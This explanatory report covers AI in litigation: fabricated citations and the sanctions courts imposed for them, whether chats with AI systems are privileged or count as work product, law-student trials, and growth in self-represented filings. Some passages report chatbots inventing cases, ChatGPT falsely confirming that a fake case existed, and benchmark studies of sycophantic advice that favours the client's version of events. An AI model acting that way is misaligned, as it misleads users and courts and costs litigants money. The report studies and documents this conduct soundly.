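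Schwartz had also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and ChatGPT had answered yes. Judge Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, because they kept defending the cases after clear warnings and made misleading statements to the court. He imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem when Avianca first raised it.

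### Real cases and false quotations in Kentucky

In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit dealt with errors that a simple search for the cited cases' names would have missed. John Farris had pleaded guilty in a federal court in Kentucky and was appealing a sentence increase for leading others in drug trafficking. His court-appointed lawyer had a staff member upload documents from the case to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI product, which produced a first draft of the brief. The lawyer then worked on the draft for six hours. He prepared the reply brief in the same way.

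In Farris's appeal, the first sign of AI use was the name of a submitted file, "CoCounsel Skill Results". The judges then checked the citations and found three quotations that do not appear in the cited sources, though the sources were real. The briefs also misdescribed two decisions. They said that the court had reversed a longer sentence in *United States v. Washington*, when it had upheld one. The brief quoted the court in *United States v. Anthony* as finding no evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone, but he had conceded that he did. The court had ruled for him on how to count participants, which had no bearing on Farris's appeal.

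The judges ordered the lawyer to explain who had written the briefs and how he had checked them. He admitted using AI, accepted responsibility and said he had no disciplinary record in 40 years of practice. The court gave him credit for his candour but refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. It also ordered new briefs from a new lawyer, which delayed the decision on Farris's sentence. The judges said that citing real cases did not excuse him, and warned that the risk remains even when a trusted legal publisher supplies the tool.

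### Five missing cases in London

In England, Frederick Ayinde challenged the London Borough of Haringey for failing to house him while it reviewed his homelessness application. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five decisions that do not exist. She also wrote that the law required the council to house him during the review, but the statute says only that it "may". The High Court's judgment in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) describes what followed.

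The council's solicitor searched for the five cases and asked Ayinde's lawyers for copies. One citation was for a case about a charity's property taxes. The law centre representing Ayinde sent a reply, drafted by the barrister, that dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors" and declined to explain it. The council had housed Ayinde by the time the matter reached a judge. The judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each towards the council's costs.

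A higher panel then considered whether to start proceedings for contempt of court. The barrister denied using AI tools for her research, though she later said that she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising it. The judges concluded that she had either deliberately included fake cases or used AI and denied it untruthfully, and that either would be contempt. They decided not to start proceedings, partly because she was so junior and there were questions about her supervision. Instead, they referred her and the law centre's solicitor to their regulators. No court has established that AI produced the five cases.

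The panel heard a second case at the same time, in which Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from two Qatari companies. A court assistant checked 45 citations submitted on his behalf and found that 18 of the cases did not exist. One of the fake decisions bore the name of the judge handling his case. Al-Haroun had done the research himself, partly with public AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking.

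The judgment's appendix wrongly states that the lawyers in *Mata* and their firm each had to pay $5,000, when they shared a single $5,000 penalty.

### What courts order

Most penalties are modest. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, and the median was $3,000. The figures combine fines with orders to pay the other side's fees. The largest, about $110,000, came from an Oregon case in which lawyers deleted fake citations but left in the statements of law the citations were meant to support. The database records a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 entries.

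Lawyers who hide the problem tend to fare worse. In February the Fifth Circuit (2026) ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 after finding that she had used AI to write most or all of a reply brief, failed to check it and then not been forthcoming. According to Vaquill, the court said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more open. In June the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It too said earlier disclosure might have led to a lighter penalty.

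Government lawyers have made the same mistakes. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a federal court found that a former Assistant US Attorney had knowingly submitted a brief with fabricated quotations and misstated holdings. It limited the sanction to a public reprimand because his career had already been damaged. The English High Court considers a reprimand insufficient except in unusual circumstances. A lawyer in England who knowingly puts false material before a court risks up to two years in prison for contempt and, in the most serious cases, criminal prosecution.

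Litigants without a lawyer can lose their case for citing invented authorities. Charlotin lists a Maine lawsuit from June 2023 in which a self-represented plaintiff cited two invented cases. The court dismissed the complaint and ordered the plaintiff to pay the other side's legal fees and costs.

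## Confidentiality of strategy discussed with an AI system

A party who discusses strategy with an AI system creates a written record, and the opponent may ask for it. If the engineer, after receiving the complaint, asked a chatbot whether she could say that she copied the calibration files only as a backup, the company's lawyers would want to read that question. US law might keep it from them under attorney-client privilege or the work-product doctrine.

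### Two protections with different rules

Attorney-client privilege covers a communication between a client and her lawyer if they keep it confidential and its purpose is to obtain or give legal advice. A client usually waives, or loses, the privilege by sharing the communication with an outsider.

Under Rule 26(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party ordinarily can't obtain work product, meaning documents that another party or its representative prepared for litigation. The opponent can overcome this protection by showing that it substantially needs the material and has no reasonable way to get its equivalent, though a lawyer's opinions and legal theories have extra protection. Work product protection is harder to waive than attorney-client privilege. Showing the material to an outsider usually doesn't waive the protection unless the outsider is an adversary or is likely to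 pass the material to one.

Neither protection hides the underlying facts. The company can ask the engineer under oath whether she copied the files, whatever she told a chatbot.

A strategy conversation with an AI system raises both questions because it resembles a consultation with a lawyer and also a litigant's private notes. However, the system isn't a lawyer, and an outside company stores the conversation on its servers.

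### United States v. Heppner

In October 2025 a grand jury charged Bradley Heppner, a business executive, with defrauding investors in GWG Holdings of more than $150 million. After learning that he was the target of the investigation, Heppner had used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to prepare about 31 documents on his possible defence. His lawyers had not suggested it. FBI agents seized the documents when they searched his home.

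Heppner's lawyers claimed that documents he had created with Claude were protected because he had given Claude information he had learned from his lawyers, had created the documents to talk to his lawyers, and had later shared the contents with them. Judge Jed Rakoff rejected the claim in *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026).

Rakoff first held that Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough to defeat the privilege claim. He also rejected a comparison with cloud-based word processors, reasoning that using one doesn't make a document privileged and that every recognised privilege requires a trusting human relationship.

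His second reason was that the conversations were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy at the time allowed it to collect users' prompts and Claude's answers, train its models on them, and disclose data to third parties, including government regulators. Heppner had also typed information from his lawyers into Claude, which waived any privilege in that information.

Rakoff found it a closer question whether Heppner had used Claude to obtain legal advice, the third element of privilege. Because no lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude, the test was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, and Claude disclaims giving any. Rakoff relied on Claude's reply when the government asked whether it could give legal advice, which reveals little about what Heppner wanted. But the ruling on privilege did not need this reason. Heppner later gave the documents to his lawyers, but handing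 an unprivileged document to a lawyer does not make it privileged.

Rakoff rejected the work product claim on different grounds. He assumed that Heppner had prepared the documents because he expected to be charged. But he held that the doctrine did not protect them, since Heppner had not made them at his lawyers' request and they did not reflect his lawyers' strategy. His lawyers conceded both points. Rakoff reasoned that the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking, and he disagreed with *Shih v. Petal Card*, a 2021 decision from his own district that had protected a party's material without requiring that a lawyer direct its preparation.

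Anthropic's terms played no part in this second ruling, so a more private service would not have changed it.

### Warner v. Gilbarco

Sohyon Warner was suing Gilbarco and a related company without a lawyer. The companies asked for everything about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit and argued that she had waived any protection by using ChatGPT. In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.* (Patti, 2026), a Michigan magistrate judge refused the request. (Magistrate judges handle many pretrial disputes in federal courts.)

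Judge Anthony Patti denied the companies' request first because they made it after discovery had closed. In the alternative, he held that Rule 26(b)(3) protected the material, that Warner had not waived the protection, and that the material was barely relevant, if at all. He wrote that ChatGPT and similar programs "are tools, not persons", and that using one does not give an adversary access to a litigant's work. In the same order, he also protected the companies' internal investigation reports.

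The order is dated 10 February 2026, although the National Law Review gives 17 February and Mondaq's *Federal Court Rejects Privilege Claims for AI-Generated Chat Materials* gives 11 February. Rakoff ruled from the bench in Heppner's case on the same day as the order and issued a written opinion on 17 February, and neither judge cited the other.

The main factual difference is that Heppner had lawyers and Warner represented herself. No lawyer directed either of them to use AI, but that counted only against Heppner, whose use of Claude was separate from his lawyers' work. The judges also applied different law on work product. Patti relied on the text of the civil rule, which mentions documents prepared by a party, while Rakoff, in a criminal case, relied on appeals court decisions about the doctrine's purpose. The providers' terms do not explain the different results on work product, because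 Patti did not examine ChatGPT's terms and Rakoff considered Claude's only when ruling on privilege.

### Whether Heppner went too far

Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), writing for Lawfare, accept the result in *Heppner* but argue that the reasoning went further than the case required and threatens access to legal help. They give the example of a defendant who uses an AI service to translate a letter to her own lawyer. She could lose the privilege too if an AI company's right to disclose data destroys confidentiality.

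In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* (Dominguez Braswell, 2026), a Colorado decision issued on the same day as their article, Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell observed that email also passes through outside companies, and asked whether everyone with a Gmail account has given up all confidentiality. But she was ruling on work product, so her decision does not contradict Rakoff's on privilege.

Defenders of the privilege ruling reply that a chatbot does more than store or carry a message, and the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* bases its defence on this point. On this view, Heppner's use of Claude was more like asking a knowledgeable friend for advice than typing notes. The reply works well for his 31 documents, since he did not need Claude to communicate with his lawyers. It doesn't fully answer the translator example, because Rakoff's reasoning about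 the provider's terms would still apply.

The work product ruling is harder to defend outside criminal cases. Dominguez Braswell found no support in Rule 26(b)(3) for requiring a lawyer's involvement, and noted that amendments in 1970 had extended the rule to material prepared by or for a party. The lawyer Colin Zick, quoted in *Massachusetts court rejects work product protection for AI documents by girlfriend* (Berkman, 2026), defends *Heppner* by arguing that the doctrine protects the work of legal advocates, so a party who bypasses them cannot claim it. This reasonably explains why the doctrine began, but in civil cases the wording of the rule weighs against his argument.

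### Rulings from March to December 2026

The Texas Lawbook separates whether a conversation with an AI system is work product from whether the user waived that protection by typing the material into a consumer service. Most judges who have reached the second question have found no waiver, because the AI provider is not an adversary. When the user has a lawyer, judges still disagree about whether the conversation is work product.

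| Case | Who used the AI system | Did that party have a lawyer? | Work product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Heppner* (federal, New York, February) | Defendant | Yes | No |
| *Warner* (federal, Michigan, February) | Plaintiff | No | Yes |
| *Morgan* (federal, Colorado, March) | Plaintiff | No | Yes, but not the tool's name |
| *Tate Group* (Texas Business Court, June) | Principal of a company | Yes | Yes, for most of the chats |
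| *Assini* (New York state court, June) | Defendant | No | Yes |
| *Shealy* (Massachusetts state court, June) | Plaintiff's girlfriend | Yes | No |

*Tate Group* and *Shealy* matter most to the engineer, who has a lawyer. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) reports that in *Tate Group*, Judge Grant Dorfman read the withheld ChatGPT conversations privately before ruling that a non-lawyer's chats can qualify as work product under the Texas rule. But according to Jones Walker, he ordered the company to hand over the pages that were not genuine work product and to identify every discovery document it had shared with ChatGPT.

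Two weeks later, a Massachusetts judge reached the opposite result. Earl Wade Shealy had forwarded documents about a disputed loan to his girlfriend, who uploaded them to ChatGPT and sent back a draft reply. Nixon Peabody's *Lessons from Shealy v. Seaside* (2026) explains that Judge Debra Squires-Lee did not consider the girlfriend to be Shealy's "representative" under the state rule, and found that no lawyer had directed the work. The rule also covers documents prepared "for" a party, which arguably describes the draft. The decision suggests that a client's own chats could also go unprotected if no lawyer directed them, but it does not decide that question.

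Squires-Lee also called AI "a tool, not a person", and concluded that ChatGPT's output revealed no lawyer's thinking and so could not receive the extra protection for opinions. Patti had used almost the same words to explain why Warner had disclosed nothing to anyone.

Zick expects *Heppner* to become the leading case, while *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?*, a survey by the law firm Baker Donelson, calls it the outlier. The survey, from mid-2026, counted at least eight opinions in about four months and no appellate ruling. The outlier label fits *Heppner*'s position on waiver better than its treatment of represented parties, on which the few decisions are split. Privilege has received less attention because most of these cases were decided on work-product grounds. In *Jones v. Delta Air Lines*, a self-represented plaintiff who kept ChatGPT open during her deposition claimed attorney-client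 privilege, but the court told her she had none without an attorney.

### Working at a lawyer's direction

The safest change the engineer could make is to let her lawyer decide when she uses an AI system for the case. Rakoff wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude, it "might arguably" have functioned like a professional assisting them, and privilege can cover communications with such a professional. He did not have to decide the point, so his remark does not settle whether privilege would apply. The argument for work product protection is stronger, because that doctrine has always protected material prepared at a lawyer's request.

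The lawyer's instruction should come before the client's conversation with the AI system, because handing over the results later did not help Heppner. A short email could record the instruction, for example by asking the client to use a particular service to prepare a timeline of her last week at work. None of these rulings decides whether a general instruction to "use AI to prepare" would be enough.

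### Choosing a service and its settings

Consumer services often keep conversations and use them for training, while business versions may offer contracts that forbid both, which strengthens the claim to confidentiality. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that Rakoff's reasoning also applies to some enterprise services that let non-lawyers ask legal questions. That follows from his first reason, since a chatbot is not a lawyer even when a contract protects the conversation.

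Bowditch's *New Tech Meets Old Law* (2026) recommends services that do not keep prompts and answers (zero data retention), train on customers' data, or disclose it to third parties. It cautions that no reported decision guarantees protection even when a service meets these conditions.

Retention settings also affect whether a party meets its duty to preserve evidence. Once a party expects a lawsuit, deleting relevant records can lead to sanctions, and a chat may be relevant even if the party thinks it is protected. The engineer should ask her lawyer before she deletes anything or turns on automatic deletion. Nixon Peabody advises companies to check whether their instructions to preserve documents cover conversations with AI systems.

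### What to leave out of a prompt

*Heppner* gives a clear reason to leave a lawyer's advice out of a prompt. The engineer can also usually get a useful answer without confessing anything. She could ask what defences exist when a former employee has company files on a personal drive, instead of explaining why she took them. The litigator Kurt Fliegauf warns in Berkman's article that a client's prompt could be a damning admission.

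If the company pasted its calibration method into a service that may share or train on it, the engineer could argue that the company had not taken reasonable measures to keep the method secret.

Documents from the other side need separate treatment. Courts in trade secret cases often issue a protective order, which limits what each party may do with the other's confidential documents, and breaching one can bring penalties even if the chat itself is work product. In *Morgan*, Dominguez Braswell barred both sides from putting confidential documents into an AI system unless the provider's contract:

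- forbids storing or using the inputs to train or improve its model;
- forbids disclosing them to third parties, except where the service needs it and they accept equivalent duties;
- lets the user delete the documents on request.

The user must keep written proof of these terms. The judge acknowledged that the clause would exclude most free and cheap services, and that this disadvantages people without lawyers. She also ordered Archie Morgan to name any AI system he had used with confidential documents, because he had not shown how the name would reveal his strategy.

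Such an order still applies to files on a personal computer if an AI agent can open them. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes *Airbnb v. Tillman*, decided on 2 December. Alan Tillman, who had no lawyer, let Codex, an agent tied to his ChatGPT account, read a folder containing Airbnb's confidential files. He argued that he had uploaded nothing, but the magistrate judge held that giving the agent access amounted to submitting the files to it. The protective order forbade this unless Tillman first certified certain safeguards in writing.

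One safeguard was that Tillman could delete the files from the AI tool, but he said he could erase his own copies and could not vouch for the provider's backups. The judge barred him from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and awarded Airbnb its expenses for the sanctions motion, but refused to ban all his use of AI in the case. A lawyer who sets up an agent therefore needs to check which folders it can read as well as what anyone types into it.

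Expert witnesses have less privacy because the other side is entitled to test their methods. According to Baker Donelson, the court in *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil* ordered production of the prompts an expert had used to select documents for her analysis. In December, Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reported a district judge's ruling that prompts an expert's team used to select documents are part of the basis for her opinions, although nobody had kept a complete record of them.

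## How lawyers and clients judge a case when AI advises them

An AI system's advice affects a lawsuit only through the lawyer or client who acts on it. A hurried reader may accept a bad suggestion that a careful reader might catch, or may ignore a good one. The best evidence on how AI changes people's legal work comes from experiments that compared law students' work with and without AI tools.

### Randomised trials with law students

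*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first such trial, in which 60 students did four tasks with or without GPT-4. Students with GPT-4 worked 12% to 32% faster, but their grades changed by less than a quarter of a point on a four-point scale.

In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested two newer tools. Vincent AI is a legal research product that uses retrieval, and OpenAI's o1-preview is a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. According to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), 127 students from Michigan and Minnesota each completed six tasks, two with each tool and two without AI, using the tools in random order. Practising lawyers helped design the tasks.

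Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work. They also raised productivity in five of the six tasks, with significant gains of 50% to 130%. Those percentages can reflect faster work as well as better work, so they don't show how much quality improved. Drafting a persuasive letter and analysing a complaint, the two tasks closest to arguing and evaluating a case, were among those that benefited most. The engineer's lawyer would start by analysing the complaint when deciding whether to file a motion to dismiss. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, an experiment with 206 law students, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues found that even using AI to highlight complaints cut the time students needed by 30%.

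The working-paper version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports that students using Vincent produced about as many hallucinations as students without AI, while o1-preview deepened the analysis but introduced some hallucinations. A lawyer using a tool like o1-preview would therefore have more to check.

The trial divided 127 students among three conditions, so each task had only about 42 students per condition, and differences between single tasks are uncertain. Both tools date from 2024. Two law firms and the two law schools paid for the trial, and Schwarcz and colleagues disclose that the tools' makers gave free access but no money.

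### Using AI early, losing it, and getting it back

Relying on AI to work faster could leave a lawyer with a weaker understanding of the law when she has to argue it without help. Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz tested this in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (April 2026), and expected to find that it did. They gave about 100 second- and third-year law students at the University of Minnesota four tasks on an unfamiliar subject, legal restrictions attached to personal property. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* quotes the instructions.

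| Task | Time limit | Early-AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out a legal rule from five sources and write a memo | 75 minutes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | No AI |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions without the sources | 10 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Apply the rule to a client's facts in a second memo | 60 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

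The second memo came closest to evaluating a strategy. Students had to identify the strengths and weaknesses of the client's position, recommend arguments and rebut the other side's.

The students who used AI did 50% to 70% better on the first memo, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. They also finished sooner, averaging about 61 minutes instead of 70, according to figures in a discussion on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026).

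When both groups then worked without AI, the students who had used it earlier wrote better second memos. Schwarcz said in Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* that AI had helped them understand the governing law. But students could consult their first memos while writing the second, and the early-AI group's first memos were better. On the multiple-choice questions, which are a cleaner test of understanding, early AI use did not reduce comprehension, though six questions are too few to detect a small loss.

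Students who revised weak memos with Gemini often improved them, while some who revised strong memos made them worse. Schwarcz suggests that tiredness and the short deadline may have contributed. Both groups revised with Gemini, so the study can't show how the strong memos would have fared after 20 minutes of revision without it. Chance may also explain part of the pattern, because a memo that scored high partly through luck will tend to score lower when someone grades a new version.

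An earlier experiment makes a real levelling effect more plausible. In *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, Choi and Schwarcz (2023) gave students law exams with and without GPT-4 and found that its effect depended heavily on the students' initial skill. If this holds for lawyers, the engineer's lawyer would gain more from using AI to learn an unfamiliar area of law than from using it to rewrite a brief she had already spent weeks on.

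These trials leave out much of what a litigator does. In the Minnesota study, the researchers chose the sources and broke the work into steps, whereas the engineer's lawyer has to decide what to research and how much risk her client can bear. An experienced lawyer might catch more of a tool's errors, or gain less from it because she already knows the law. The graders also weren't judges, so a higher mark doesn't mean a better chance in court. Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial with practising litigators, or one that follows the work through to a ruling.

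Lawyers may also discount advice because they believe an AI wrote it. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), 75 lawyers and law students rated legal documents and preferred those they believed a person had written. Members of the public may instead prefer AI advice. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) found that they favoured a model's legal advice over a lawyer's, even though they could tell the two apart. This preference is over-reliance only when the model's advice is worse, but it may lead a client to trust a chatbot's estimate over her own lawyer's.

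### Advice that leans towards the person asking

A client normally describes a dispute from her own side, and a sycophantic model will tend to agree with her. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy in longer conversations, cites research that links this tendency to human ratings that reward agreement and to models, trained on those ratings, that do the same. A good lawyer acknowledges a client's concern without endorsing an unsupported claim, a distinction that *FIGS* also draws.

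The most direct legal evidence comes from *DLawBench*. Legal experts rewrote each of 461 Chinese and US cases in two versions, one giving what the client believed and the other what the court found. The model under test could question a simulated client, who spoke from the first version, for up to ten turns before writing a memo. Other models, given the court's findings, then graded the memo.

GPT-5.5, the best of the 26 models tested by June 2026, scored 0.84 out of 1 for collecting the relevant facts but only 0.58 for treating them correctly, for example by noting that a court might not accept the client's version. In one dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.95 for collecting facts and made no unsupported claims, but it scored zero on the legal issues because it did not check whether any contract or policy promised the bonus before adopting the client's theory that the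 employer had underpaid wages.

Models gave worse advice to clients who deferred to them or were reluctant to talk. Clients who challenged the model got advice nearly as good as cooperative clients. In one case with a reluctant client, Kimi-K2.6 filled gaps in the client's story with assumptions that made the claim look stronger.

*DLawBench* interprets a large gap between how well a model collects facts and how well it handles them as a sign of sycophancy. But a model that knew little employment law could produce the same gap without favouring anyone. A tester could measure bias separately by giving a model the same neutral case file twice, once on behalf of each party, and asking both times for the chance that the plaintiff wins. The difference between the answers would be the bias. Nobody appears to have published this test for legal disputes, so the size of the bias is unknown.

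Even a moderate slant could change a decision. In the earlier dispute between the sensor company and the competitor, suppose the company's chance of winning at trial is 45%, but each side's chatbot shifts that estimate by 10 points in its user's favour. The company would be told 55%, which would be enough for it to refuse the $150,000 offer, and the competitor would be told 35%. The range of settlements acceptable to both sides would shrink from $380,000 to $245,000. They could still settle, but they would have less room for hard bargaining.

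Outside law, *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measured how much six models' answers shifted when the user's wording implied one view or its opposite. The answers shifted more when the user sounded more certain. Telling the models not to be sycophantic helped moderately and sometimes backfired. Having them consider how they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite brought the effect close to zero, and the models still responded to real evidence. The engineer could apply this by asking how the chatbot would answer if she had said that the company's security measures were reasonable.

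A model's assessment can also be slanted against the user. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) found that larger models were more easily misled than smaller ones by false legal material that looked authoritative. If the engineer pasted in a confident letter from the company's lawyers that misstated the law, a model might accept the misstatement and underrate her defence. Some models were less easily misled when asked to pick out the incorrect statement, so it may help her to ask what is wrong with the letter instead of what it means for her.

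### Clients who bring AI advice to settlement talks

In Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* (November 2026), attorneys say clients' use of AI makes cases harder to resolve. They say it gives clients unrealistic expectations, brings inaccurate or irrelevant case law into the discussion and makes clients second-guess their lawyers more often.

This evidence is lawyers' testimony, and nobody has measured how often clients second-guess their lawyers because of a chatbot. A lawyer will remember the client who refused a sensible offer because of a chatbot, but may never learn that another client accepted one for the same reason. Lawyers also benefit when clients trust them over a free alternative. And some second-guessing is justified, since lawyers were overconfident about their own cases before chatbots existed.

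AI advice is now common enough for most litigators to encounter it. *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill* (Davies, 2026) cites a survey by Clio, a legal software company, in which nearly one in four US adults had used AI to answer a legal question and 46% said they would ask AI before contacting a lawyer. *More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work* (Robert, 2026) reports that more clients are using AI this way.

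Davies, a practising lawyer, describes clients who have one question and send 20 pages of AI research. Checking it takes time, and the lawyer may bill the client for it. For example, a client facing a charge in Kansas may find a promising ruling from Tennessee, and the lawyer then has to find out whether Kansas courts follow the same rule and whether the facts match.

Missing facts can do more damage than a wrong citation. In Davies's example, a business owner asks whether a late shipment lets her cancel a supply contract. A chatbot may point her to the right clause, but a lawyer would also ask what she told the supplier when she learned of the delay. If she never mentions that exchange, the chatbot can describe the law accurately and still be wrong about her case.

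Cooke (2026), in *Your client has already asked AI. Use it*, argues that firms that read and correct a client's chatbot analysis will earn more trust than firms that dismiss it. Reading it may also explain why the chatbot and the lawyer disagree. If the engineer's chatbot gives her a 70% chance and her lawyer gives her 45%, the lawyer may see from her prompt that she left out the copied files. Before reading the conversation, her lawyer should consider whether the company could obtain it.

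### People who sue without a lawyer

Self-represented litigants have no one to make that correction, and their numbers have grown. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share of cases with a self-represented party was about 11% for many years and reached 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. The increase was concentrated in areas like civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, where the main task is to write a clear account of what happened. But for intellectual property suits, the engineer's kind of case, Cohen-Sasson (2026) found in *The New Pro Se* almost no change in the share that plaintiffs filed without a lawyer.

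Shah and Levy also ran 1,600 complaints through software that detects AI-written text. It flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that such detectors are unreliable and that the one benchmark the study cites did not cover legal text. However, the detector wrongly flagged only one of 800 complaints in the study's sample that were written before chatbots were available, which partly addresses the objection. The detector could still miss AI text that a person had reworded, in which case the true share would be higher than 18%.

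The response is more convincing about causes. Household debt was rising over the same years, and in 2025 the federal government cut back the agencies that sue on behalf of consumers and victims of discrimination. Either change could send more people to court without a lawyer. Shah and Levy call their own study descriptive.

Zhang, Esposito and Yang tried to separate some of these causes in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) by comparing ordinary cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 federal districts. Self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points more in the ordinary cases, or 5.7 points after an adjustment for earlier trends. The comparison controls for changes that affected both kinds of case equally, such as a district's new way of recording who has a lawyer, but not for the effect of household debt, which matters much less in prison. Chatbots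 probably explain part of the increase, but how much is uncertain. The researchers work for micro1, the company behind *LegalReasonBench*.

Zhang and colleagues also model the choice to sue without a lawyer. In their model, the value of suing is the chance of winning times the size of the claim, minus either the lawyer's fee or the cost of drafting the papers oneself. People who sue alone are less likely to win, but AI reduces their drafting cost. Suppose a lawyer costs $30,000 and gives a 50% chance of success, while a person acting alone has a 20% chance and spends $5,000 worth of time on drafting. Suing alone is then the best choice for claims worth between $25,000 and about $83,000. If AI halves the drafting cost, the range widens to between $12,500 and about $92,000. Some people who would otherwise have given up now sue, and some who would have hired a lawyer now sue alone.

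Both decisions make sense if people know their chances, but slanted advice could lead them to choose wrongly. If a chatbot convinces someone with a $120,000 claim that she has a 30% chance of winning on her own, suing alone seems worth $33,500, more than the $30,000 she would expect with a lawyer. At her true chance of 20%, suing alone is worth $21,500, so following the advice costs her $8,500 on average.

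Cohen-Sasson looked at what happened to complaints that appeared to be AI-written, based on their even sentence lengths, varied vocabulary and use of words common in AI prose. The table covers civil rights and certain other statutory cases, filed after ChatGPT's release by plaintiffs who wrote their own complaint instead of using a court form.

| | Flagged as AI-written | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
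| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Plaintiff's first appearance in the sample | 79% | 70% |
| Dismissed, among cases that had ended | 61% | 54% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% (3 of 47) | 8.4% (28 of 333) |

More citations did not lead to better results. With only three wins among the flagged cases, the difference in win rates means little, but the gap in dismissals is unlikely to be due to chance. That gap may exist because AI led people with weaker claims to sue, not because it made their complaints worse. Timing could also exaggerate the gap. Flagged complaints became more common over the period, so they were newer on average, and the new cases that have already ended are disproportionately those that judges dismissed quickly.

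The growth in filings also affects courts and opponents. Shah and Levy counted the docket entries, such as motions, responses and orders, in the first 180 days of self-represented cases. By mid-2025, the number per court was 158% above its pre-AI average.

It is harder to tell whether chatbots have helped people with good claims. Georgetown Law reads Shah and Levy's data as showing that self-represented litigants now lose 6% less and settle 3% more than before ChatGPT. Those figures include people who never used AI, and Shah and Levy see little change in the quality of the cases. Levy told MLex in *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that self-represented litigants still very rarely win.

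More people could benefit even if the win rate stays the same. Cohen-Sasson found that filings by self-represented plaintiffs rose from 4,152 to 6,423 per quarter, so a constant win rate would eventually produce about 55% more wins. Cohen-Sasson also argues that a hearing, whatever its result, has value to a person who would otherwise not have reached a court.

Judge Dominguez Braswell, who decided *Morgan*, finds errors in some AI-assisted filings but can often follow the arguments better than when litigants write alone, according to The Executive Brief's *AI is supercharging self-filed lawsuits, and courts are scrambling*. Making a sound claim clearer may be the most likely way for a chatbot to help the person bringing it. Federal judges already read self-represented litigants' papers generously and overlook many technical defects, but they still have to understand what the person is claiming.

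## How a lawyer can check the recommendations

Arguments and forecasts need different checks, and the professional rules are much more specific about arguments. A lawyer can verify a cited decision by reading it, but she can't verify a forecast of a 70% chance of winning from the result of the case, because either result is consistent with it.

### What the rules require

The main national guidance for US lawyers is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association's ethics committee issued in July 2024. It is advisory and applies existing professional duties to generative AI. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. For instance, if she has tested a tool on some of the contracts in a large set and found its summaries accurate, she may not need to read the whole set herself. Before filing a court paper, however, she must review the AI system's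 analysis and citations and correct any misstatement, misleading argument or omission of controlling authority.

Rule 11 requires "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" before anyone files a paper, as Judge Jennifer Choe-Groves (2026) explained in *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc.* In that patent dispute, the plaintiff's lawyer used an AI system to outline and draft a reply brief. The draft cited no fake cases, but one section proposed a meaning for the patent's terms that differed from the one his own client had been arguing for. He edited the draft by jumping between sections and missed that page. The defendants had already answered the mistaken argument, so both sides had to withdraw parts of their briefs. The judge did not sanction him, because he had reported the error quickly and taken responsibility.

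A client who signs a court paper takes on the duty of inquiry too, even if she has a lawyer. The U.S. Supreme Court held this in *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications* (1991), under an earlier version of Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11.

Rule 11 covers whether a legal argument has support in the law, which is not quite the same as whether each citation is accurate. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense*, the judge considered the government lawyer's legal arguments valid despite his false quotations, so she relied on the court's inherent power instead of Rule 11. Florida's Supreme Court addressed citations directly in *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026). Under the amended rule, anyone who signs a filing represents that the authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The rule took effect on 15 June 2026 and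 also covers people without a lawyer. Possible sanctions range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

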